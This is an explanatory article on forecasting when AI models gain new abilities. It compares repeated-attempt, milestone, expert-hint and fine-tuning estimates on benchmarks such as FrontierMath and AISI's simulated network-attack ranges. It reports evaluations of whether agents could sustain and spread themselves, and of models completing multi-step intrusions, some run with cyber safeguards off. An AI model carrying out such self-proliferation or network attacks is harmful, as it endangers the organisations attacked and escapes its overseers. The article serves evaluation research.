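According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, above GPT-5's result from 32 runs but below the pooled 57%. The problem-by-problem check that Epoch wanted is possible on Tier 4, the 48 hardest private problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the breakdown for GPT-5.2 Pro, and the published totals imply the same breakdown for GPT-5.4 Pro.

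| Later model and test | Solved by any earlier run | Solved in one later run | Of those solved before | Of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 13 of 48 (27%) | 15 (31%) | 11 of 13 | 4 of 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 18 (38%) | 17 of 18 | 1 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 165 of 290 (57%) | about 145 (50%) | not published | not published |

An earlier success was a strong sign that a later model would solve the same problem. The pooled share also came within 7 points of the later score in all three rows. Using the previous best single-run score as the forecast would have missed by 12 points in the first row, and using GPT-5's 29% would have missed by 21 points in the last.

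However, the pooled share is a convenient measure to choose in hindsight. It grows with every added run, and it doesn't indicate when a single run will match it. It also wasn't an upper limit, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved four problems that no model had solved before. Tool access also differed between runs. The 32 GPT-5 runs had no web search, while GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that shortened the work.

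OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of the problems, so answers could have leaked. The Tier 4 results show no sign of this, because GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI and 18% of the rest.

The comparison stops in June 2026, when Epoch replaced the test set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 42% of the original problems as corrected or removed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores across the board on the new version, with Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Those scores are not a valid test of the 2025 estimate that repeated runs of the models then available would level off below 70%.

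The corrections are another reason to doubt that estimate. Epoch had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but about 43% of those in Tiers 1–3 needed correction or removal. If no model could earn credit on a flawed problem, only about 57% of the problems were solvable, and models had already solved 57%. The match may be a coincidence, since a correct answer probably still earned credit on some flawed problems. But errors in the answer key may explain part of the apparent limit on what models could solve.

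### Does training only make occasional successes reliable?

After initial training, developers now improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and an automatic checker rewards the attempts that succeed. Some researchers argue that this only makes the model reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. If so, a tester could have the model make enough attempts before reinforcement learning to list every task it would later do reliably.

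The claim means little without a limit on attempts because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually solve any problem. With realistic limits, the main support comes from mathematics without tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which models with and without reinforcement learning solved similar shares of problems once both had many attempts.

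Zhai and colleagues suspected that tasks involving tool use would be different. To name the nationality of a film's director, a model may have to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that name. If each attempt allows only one search, extra attempts don't let the model use the first result in a second search. The researchers therefore defined pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. They estimated it the same way as pass@k, with c counted separately for each T.

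The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 200 search questions, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating worked examples. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each copy solved at least once in 64 attempts with up to five searches. The copies could not search on the mathematics problems, which were not part of the training.

| Task | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost |
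|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model new abilities on tasks with dependent searches, but the evidence is suggestive but weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling dependent and independent searches gives ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. However, both kinds of search had the same gains and losses, so these counts do not show that dependence made the difference. A problem with no successes in 64 attempts may also have had a true pass rate of up to 4.6%.

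The contrast with imitation is clearer. On dependent searches, reinforcement learning solved nine problems that imitation did not and missed one that imitation solved. A forecast from the original model's pass@k would therefore have to account for the type of training that follows.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple reason why training can bring out abilities that repeated attempts miss. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, so there is a 73% chance that 128 attempts all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time.

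One study trained models on single operations in invented algebra systems, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Success rates on these expressions correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training had pass rates above 12.5% afterwards. Training also made the models worse at some skills, including some single operations, so occasional success before training does not guarantee reliable success afterwards.

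So far, the claim fits self-contained mathematics problems best. It fails on long tasks when a model can do each step separately but almost never completes them all in one attempt, which is a good reason to measure the steps as well.

### Signs that a pass rate is misleading

Guessable answers are the easiest problem to spot. With four options, random guessing succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so pass@k is useless for multiple-choice tests. Models can guess open-ended answers too. Hu and colleagues removed nine of their 50 Emoji Movie questions because the titles were common words such as "it", which small and large models produced about equally often. A pass rate that is above zero but does not rise with model size may reflect this kind of guessing. Models can also reach correct answers through bad reasoning, but when Brown and colleagues read 105 successful GSM8K solutions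 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that over 90% were sound.

Faulty graders distort results more as attempts accumulate. If a test suite wrongly accepts 1% of bad solutions, a model that never solves the problem will appear to solve it within 250 attempts 92% of the time. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent tests for 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues, though removing those issues barely changed their results. Graders can also hide real ability by rejecting correct solutions. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. One GSM8K problem had a wrong answer key, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama sometimes gave that wrong answer, while the 70-billion-parameter one never did in 10,000 attempts.

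Averages can hide the problems that matter most for a warning. Hu and colleagues give pass rates for one easy and one hard HumanEval problem:

| Parameters | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 billion | 5.1% | 0% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 billion | 35.1% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 billion | 36.3% | 0.06% | 18.2% |
| 0.9 billion | 56.8% | 0.19% | 28.5% |
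| 1.5 billion | 79.7% | 0.81% | 40.2% |

The average pass rate comes almost entirely from the easy problem, so it will level off as that problem nears 100%. The pass rate on the hard problem has risen thirteenfold over the last three models. Grouping problems by difficulty, as OpenAI did, or fitting each one separately keeps this increase visible.

Testers who can't run thousands of attempts often extrapolate pass@k from a small number, usually by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. This method is unreliable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the fitted points all come from the same attempts and are not equally precise, and that the relationship may be straight only at large k.

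Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k^0.5 + 0.1/k^0.05. On a log-log plot, a straight line through the points at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 2% will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the formula gives 7%. The curve bends because the first term dominates at the start but shrinks faster, so the second term eventually accounts for most of what is left.

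The unsolved share also falls at very different rates on different tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) estimates that on SWE-bench Lite, excluding issues with unreliable tests, it falls as k^(−0.12), where k is the number of attempts. Halving it would take more than 300 times as many attempts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval, it falls as k^(−0.34), so halving it would take about eight times as many.

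Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how success rates are distributed across problems, assuming a flexible curve called a beta distribution, and calculate pass@k from that. They also give more attempts to the hardest problems, which largely determine pass@k when k is large. With an average of at most 100 attempts per problem, their method predicted results from 10,000 attempts at least as accurately as older methods in every case they tested. It assumes that attempts are independent and that no problem has a success rate of exactly zero, so its predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows, which will be too optimistic on a benchmark with broken problems.

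## Counting completed steps on tasks no model could finish

Running a model thousands of times is practical on a short mathematics problem, but not on a task that takes an agent hours. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it use tools and act many times in a row. If the agent never finishes the task, partial credit for the steps it completes may be the only score that changes. Some testers use these steps to estimate how often the agent would finish the whole task, and others only count them.

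### Multiplying the success rates of the stages

Phuong and colleagues proposed a way to estimate rare successes in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The tester splits the task into milestones, which are subtasks that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. The agent starts at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and the tester records how often it succeeds. With four milestones, the estimated success rate for the whole task is

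P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × P(M₄ | M₃)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of completing the second milestone once the first is done. The tester can prepare the starting points from a human-written solution or from the agent's own successful attempts at earlier milestones.

In this invented example, two models make 100 attempts at each milestone.

| Milestone | Older model | Newer model |
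|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Estimated success on the whole task | 0.4% | 8.4% |

The older model would have a 67% chance of finishing none of 100 full runs, and the tester could learn very little from that result. The milestone attempts give an estimate of the model's chance of finishing and also show that the fourth milestone limits the model most.

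Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that splitting a task into milestones never makes the estimate noisier, provided that the agent must pass every milestone in order. The squared relative error is roughly the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1) over the milestones, divided by the number of attempts at each, where pᵢ is the success rate at milestone i. For the older model, this gives a typical error of about 39% of the estimate, compared with 158% for 100 full runs. Matching the milestone estimate's precision would take about 1,600 full runs.

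A tester could forecast a later model's performance by extrapolating each milestone's success rate and multiplying the results. But the product first has to be accurate for existing models.

### Pricing an expert's help in bits

When an agent could not complete a task even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues turned to a human expert. At each step, the tester samples several possible actions from the model and sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. If that action is number i on the list, the help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The tester adds up the bits for the whole task and estimates the agent's unaided success rate as 2 to the power of minus the total.

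If the expert picks the first, first, third and second actions on four successive lists, the help amounts to 1, 1, 3.6 and 2.6 bits. The total is about 8.2 bits, which gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 288.

The formula counts the expert's choice as information that the agent lacked, so a less probable action adds more bits. The implied probabilities for the agent's first, second and third choices are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and over an endless list they add up to 1. Even the agent's top choice adds one bit, so each step halves the estimate even when the agent needs no help.

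### How the estimates compared with full runs

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks, such as debugging a program or following a trail of puzzles through folders. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 on some easier tasks, attempted each full task and each milestone 100 times. The expert method used three runs per task, with 16 possible actions at each step.

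The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, the agent had to submit the right value at every milestone, in order. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Full runs, strict rule | Full runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
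| Marathon pace | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

Under the strict rule, the true success rate fell inside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and all ten estimates were too low. The agents succeeded in 58% of runs on average, while the milestone estimates averaged 44% and the expert estimates 3%. The expert averages exclude failed runs, which would each have implied a success rate of zero.

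The milestone estimates were too low because agents found other routes to the answer. On the scavenger hunt, GPT-4o got the final answer in 79 runs but submitted all the intermediate values correctly and in order in only 46. Larger tasks usually allow more routes. For example, a programmer can fix the bugs in a large program in many orders, but a fixed list of milestones includes only one order.

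The expert method fails mainly because it multiplies the estimate by at most one half at each step. If almost any action would make progress, the factor should be close to 1. In the doubling task, the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result and continues through eight milestones. GPT-3.5 finished 96% of the time, but the expert estimate was 0.4%, about what the method gives when eight steps in a row each get the maximum factor of one half.

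A different conversion from bits to probability would not solve this, because two tasks can have the same bit count and very different success rates. Højmark and colleagues point out that a tester can add trivial steps, such as printing a line of text, to an easy task until its bit count matches that of a hard one.

These results provide less evidence about rare successes. Only the script-editing task had a final-answer success rate below 25%, and the agent succeeded at it in three of 100 runs. The expert estimate was closer than the milestone estimate on that task, but one task with three successes is weak evidence about abilities that models do not yet have.

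### What an underestimate does to a warning

With 50% as the threshold for usable performance, the models could already do five of the ten tasks. The milestone method put four of those five above the threshold. The expert method put none above it, so an observer relying on that method would have thought all five abilities were still to come.

The milestone estimate was 99% of the true rate on repeated doubling, 50% on the scavenger hunt and about 3% on the script-editing task, so no single correction would work. If the estimate were always half the true rate, for example, both would grow by the same factor from one model to the next, and a forecaster could correct the estimate once an agent had finished some runs.

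The bias may also change as models improve. If newer models find more routes that the milestones leave out, their estimated success rates will grow too slowly and the warning will come too late. Prepared starting points can instead make the estimates too high, because an agent may find a human's clean solution to the early stages easier to continue than its own half-working one.

### What forty failures can rule out

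Phuong and colleagues' task "Implement paper" had four milestones and was part of a set that tested whether an agent could sustain and spread itself. Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. From these failures, the researchers estimated that the chance of success in one complete run was below 1 in 2,700.

The calculation starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After ten failures at a milestone, the average estimate of its success rate is 1 in 12, and multiplying four such estimates gives about 1 in 21,000. The published bound is higher because it is the upper end of a 97.5% interval. It is still very low for only 40 attempts because the method multiplies four small numbers.

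*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.

| What happens after a failure | Attempts covered by the record |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the start | 185 (169 without a computer-assisted proof) |
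| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

The difference is so large because an agent that keeps its progress does not need four successes in a row. If the success rate is the same at every milestone, forty failures are compatible, at that level of confidence, with a rate of up to about 8.8%. At that rate, an agent that has to start over after each failure has less than a 0.6% chance of finishing within 100 attempts, compared with about 98% for one that keeps its progress.

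This is consistent with the original bound, which concerned a single complete run. For that case, the new calculation puts the limit even lower, at about 1 in 16,600. But both results assume that the prepared starting points represent real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that there is no other route to the goal and that attempts do not succeed or fail together for some hidden reason. The test did not check these assumptions.

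Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra also had identical scores, so a tester could not tell from the milestones whether the larger model was closer to finishing. The tester would have needed easier milestones or many more attempts.

### Simulated attacks on a company network

Models completed more steps over time on a task from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, before any model finished it. The task, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The network is weakly defended, and nobody actively tries to stop the attack. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

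The April 2026 results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Model | Results published | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
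| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten runs. A difference between zero and three finishes in ten runs could easily be chance, but the other six models that AISI ran with the full token budget finished none of their 40 combined runs. If a 50% completion rate counts as usable, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint fell short and the newer one passed, with six finishes in ten runs. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, however, and a lower threshold may suit an attack that can be retried.

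AISI's posts contain no forecast of when a model would first finish the range, and AISI says the trend it fitted to the length of tasks models can complete is not a prediction. An observer therefore has to make up any alarm rule afterwards. For example, an alarm set at an average of half the steps would have gone off for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, about two months before Mythos Preview. That would have been useful notice, but there was no particular reason beforehand to choose half.

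### Why the average number of steps can mislead

Predicting when models will finish requires converting an average step count into a finish rate. The simplest assumption is that every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps then implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a finish rate of about 22%. It finished none of its ten runs, which would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. For Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps, the same assumption gives a finish rate of about 46%, but AISI observed 30%.

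Those figures are not far enough apart to reject the assumption, but very different agents can produce the same average. The three agents below are invented.

| Agent | Average steps | Finish rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes each step about 95.3% of the time | 16 | 22% |
| Always passes the first 16 steps and never the 17th | 16 | 0% |
| Fails the first step half the time and otherwise passes everything | 16 | 50% |

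Only step 17 blocks the second agent. If it learned to pass that step 30% of the time and found the later ones easy, its finish rate would rise from zero to 30%, but its average would rise by less than five steps, to 20.8. Before the change, its step count would not have shown whether it was close to passing step 17.

Mythos Preview's results look somewhat like this. Its ten runs completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three runs that finished. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average of 16, so most of the improvement in the average came from the finished runs. A list of where each run stopped would have been more informative than the average alone.

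Early steps can also be a poor guide to later ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, so a forecaster who ranked models by that measure would have put it first. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 but then stalled, getting only about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

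AISI notes that step counts alone are not enough to determine why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for a particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going. This matters for forecasting because better training might quickly fix a missing skill, while trouble with long plans could affect every long task.

The number of completed steps also depends on the token budget. Models were still completing more steps as they approached the 100-million-token limit, so comparisons between them have to use the same budget. Several of AISI's curves also average fewer runs beyond 10 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to that point and five beyond it, so the smaller sample could explain part of any change in its curve there.

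More runs would help. AISI estimates that a full run costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. A model that finishes 1% of the time would need about 300 runs, or $25,500, to have a 95% chance of finishing at least once. That is a lot for one task, but affordable for a government institute that wants warning of a serious ability.

### Abilities hidden behind a blocking step

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial control systems as well as ordinary computers. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed to finish it. According to AISI, it got stuck in the sections with ordinary computers, so the failure did not show that it was bad at the industrial part. The newer checkpoint finished three of ten runs, the first time any model had completed the range.

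This jump occurred between two checkpoints of the same model, and AISI warns that large improvements do not always require a new release. A retrospective test that uses only release dates would treat both checkpoints as one model and miss the change.

A tester could have tested the steps after the blocking one by starting some runs in the industrial section. Used this way, the milestone method adds information that full runs cannot supply. Multiplying the success rates at successive stages of the same full runs only gives the share of runs that finished, and if no run gets past a step, there is no data on later steps. Runs started beyond the blocking step would show whether the model needs to improve at one step or at many.

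Counting completed steps is harder on a task without a planned route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in every completed run, all with their cyber safeguards turned off. The successful models found routes that AISI had not planned, so a list of expected steps could have missed the progress it was meant to measure. A tester could still give credit for broader milestones that any successful route has to reach.

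## Making tasks easier for small models with hints and fine-tuning

The milestone method helps an agent by starting it partway through a task. A forecaster can also vary the amount of help. If small models score zero on a benchmark, the forecaster gives them enough help to succeed sometimes, measures how their scores change with the amount of help and model size, and uses these trends to predict what a larger model would score without help.

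In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues made tasks easier for small models by giving them hints, using a formula they call a hinted scaling law. Earlier work used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

### Three kinds of hint

Each problem needs a worked solution. The hint level, H, sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original problem. Suppose the solution to an invented problem is "Three boxes hold 36 eggs, and subtracting the 5 broken ones gives the answer." At H = 0.5, the model might see one of these:

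| Kind of hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Truncation (the first part of the solution) | Three boxes hold 36 eggs, and subtracting |
| Masking (random words hidden) | Three ■ hold ■ eggs, ■ subtracting ■ 5 ■ ones ■ the ■ |

Logit mixing instead uses a stronger model as a teacher. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The tester adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's logits and samples the next token from the total. H can exceed 1, and when it is very high, the teacher effectively determines the answer.

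On the Delphi ladder, masking raised GSM8K scores steadily, while truncation did little until it revealed most of the solution. With half the words masked, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. With truncation, no model below 10²² FLOPs scored above 12%, even when shown the whole solution. One reason may be that the researchers deleted every occurrence of the answer from the truncated solutions but only the final line from the masked ones, so the masked solutions could still contain it.

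A hint that gives away the answer is useless for forecasting. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues simulated a test that supplies the right answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model try. A model with an unaided score of a then scores H + (1 − H)a. Two models that both score zero unaided therefore get identical scores at every hint level, so the hinted scores add no information. A useful hint must raise the scores of some of these models more than others.

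### Reading the forecast at zero help

The researchers fitted one formula to the scores of all the small models at all hint levels:

score(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of parameter count |
| β₁ | How far a tenfold increase in scale moves a model along the curve |
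| β₂ | How far one unit of hint moves it |
| β₃ | Where the curve starts |
| L and A | The bottom and top of the S-shaped curve |
| F | A floor, which keeps the score flat until the curve rises above it |

One unit of hint has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in scale. The next table uses invented values of β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = 6, with a curve that runs from 0 to 100% and no floor.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
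|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1% | 2.3% | 32% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.5% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 10²¹ | 2.3% | 32% | 90% |
| 10²³ | 32% | 90% | 99% |

A forecaster with only the first two models would learn little from their unaided scores, but the hinted scores are far enough from zero to measure. On the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 and half a unit of hint adds 3. A full unit of hint therefore adds as much as four tenfold increases in compute, so the 10¹⁹ model's score with a full hint, 32%, is also the forecast for a 10²³ model with none.

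The forecast works only if the exchange rate between hints and compute stays the same for larger models and weaker hints. This assumption was roughly right for the data van Adrichem and colleagues collected. The six-parameter formula differed from the measured scores by an average of 1.7 points with logit mixing and a little over 3 with masking or truncation. Fitting every model and hint level separately, with 42 to 102 parameters per family, reduced the error only to between 1.6 and 1.8 points. But on Delphi, the masking and truncation scores differed most from the formula near the floor, where the forecast starts.

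### A thousandfold forecast on Delphi

The best forecast came from logit mixing, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the full solution in its prompt. It used models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, all of which scored near zero without help, and predicted the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. The standard curve fitted to unaided scores was off by 13 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast extrapolated over a similar range of compute, but only for problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

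Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the forecast with nine cut-offs. The average error was 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, occurred when the biggest model in the fit had 0.03% of the target's compute. The forecast stabilized once that share reached about 0.2%.

Accurate prediction required several training runs at each size. With only the ladder's original runs, mostly one per compute budget, the average error rose to 10.2 points. This fits the finding in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) that otherwise identical models can gain the same ability at different points in training, and some small ones never gain it. Repeating small runs adds little compute, since three runs at 10²⁰ FLOPs use 0.3% as much as the target run at 10²³.

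Masking and truncation do not require a teacher. Used alone, masking gave forecasts that were substantially too low and truncation gave forecasts that were too high when the target had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit. Averaging the two forecasts worked well because their errors partly cancelled, but a forecaster could not have counted on that.

The two-step method was also tested on GSM8K, using the loss per byte on worked solutions. With only the small Delphi models, it predicted almost no improvement and was 16 to 24 points off. Adding eleven outside models, as Marin did, fixed the conversion curve, but forecasts from early cut-offs were still poor because the 10²³ model sits near the steepest part of that curve. Another approach treated repeated attempts as a hint, counting each doubling of k in pass@k as one unit. This generally improved on the standard curve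 but did worse than averaging masking and truncation.

These are hindcasts, and the researchers chose the formula after seeing scores from the whole ladder, including the target. The target also scores below a 50% threshold, so the test shows only that the method can predict the early part of a jump, not when an ability becomes usable. With logit mixing, the top of the curve, A, is the teacher's score. The formula uses the same A for unaided models, so it cannot forecast that a larger model will beat the teacher.

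### Results on released model families

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma 3. The benchmarks were AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. Including those for Delphi, they made 19 forecasts using the average of masking and truncation, and 17 beat the standard curve. Across all families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

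The 19 forecasts are not fully independent, because they share five target models and differ mainly in how many smaller models were used in the fit. The standard curve is also a weak baseline when it is fitted only to near-zero scores. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100% on AIME, which was 88 points too high. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points, but a forecast of no change would have been off by only about 12. On Humanity's Last Exam, the largest Qwen3 model scored about 11% and the smaller ones between 2% and 4%, so a forecast of no change would have been off by 6 to 8 points. The hints probably helped, but by much less than the fivefold fall in median error suggests.

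Because van Adrichem and colleagues left out benchmarks on which a whole family scored zero, these tests also give no false-alarm rate. This is a serious gap because whenever hinted scores improve with scale, β₁ is positive and the formula predicts that unaided models will eventually gain the ability. Small models could get better at following a worked solution without getting any closer to finding one, and the formula would then predict a jump far too early.

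Delphi was the only true scaling ladder in the study. Models within each of the other families may differ in training as well as size, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the method.

Solutions and teachers can also be hard to find. Frontier models wrote the solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, and the researchers kept only questions for which they could get a correct solution. For an ability that no model has yet, people would have to write the solutions. A teacher for logit mixing must share the small model's tokenizer, the system that divides text into tokens. Teachers from the Qwen and Gemma families tended to mention the hint in their answers, and using them led to poor forecasts.

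The same value of H can also help some models more than others. Larger Qwen2.5 models had more extreme logits, so the teacher influenced them less. At H = 1, when student and teacher preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice became the top-ranked token 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with the 7-billion-parameter one. As a result, smaller models outscored larger ones at some hint levels. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely corrected this and cut the forecast error from 6.4 points to 4.8, but the researchers devised the correction after seeing the problem.

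### Ranking models that all score near zero

A forecaster waiting for a capability jump needs to know which failing model is closest to succeeding. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues chose seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and another seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. They established the models' true ranking on each benchmark with thousands of attempts per problem on AIME and about a thousand per problem on Humanity's Last Exam.

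Ranking the seven models by their loss on the worked solutions put 14 of the 21 pairs in the right order on AIME but only 10 on Humanity's Last Exam, no better than chance. Ranking them by their results with hints did better on both benchmarks. One attempt per problem with a truncated solution as a hint ranked the models about as well as five or six attempts without hints.

The target ranking is doubtful on Humanity's Last Exam. Pass@50 and average accuracy ranked the models in the same order on AIME, but on the exam they agreed on only about 11 of the 21 pairs. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also had a higher average score on the exam than the 32-billion-parameter one. There were too many attempts for sampling noise to explain this, but when scores are only 2% or 3%, lucky guesses may affect them as much as ability does. The log-probability proxy may therefore have failed partly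 because the models had little ability for it to detect.

### Fine-tuning brings the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used training examples as the help. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes scores leave the floor at an earlier stage of pretraining, and that more examples move this point further. They described each curve as flat until pretraining loss falls to a value E, and rising in a straight line after that. With D fine-tuning examples,

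E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are fitted values. To forecast the jump without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted this formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model that had not yet made the jump, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives losses in nats, units based on natural logarithms. The forecasts use every 3-billion-parameter checkpoint, and the last column shows how much earlier the checkpoints could have ended with the forecast still accurate to within 0.1 nats.

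| Task | Forecast loss at the jump | Actual loss | Longest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9-fold |

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous for leads this short. In the Llama 2 figures that Snell and colleagues use elsewhere, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats took about 2.6 times the compute, which is more than the lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA. The MMLU forecast with the 4.3-fold lead missed by 0.076 nats, which corresponds to roughly a factor of two in compute.

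The method also fails abruptly. Removing one more checkpoint from that MMLU forecast increased the error to 0.66 nats, and the 90% interval excluded the true value, so the forecaster would have had no warning. Even with every checkpoint, the true value fell outside the 90% interval on two of the four tasks. The method also only forecasts when scores will rise above the floor, which may be long before they reach a usable level.

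On MMLU, giving the model five examples instead of none had almost no effect on when the jump appeared, and the same was true of training a short artificial prefix for the prompt. A very small update to the model's weights made the jump appear in smaller models, shifting it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Worked-solution hints can help without changing the weights, presumably because they contain information about the particular problem.

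Snell and colleagues made one forecast for an ability the model family did not yet have. The three Llama 2 models they tested scored between 0.04% and 0.16% on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The researchers predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

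### Starting a coding agent partway through a successful run

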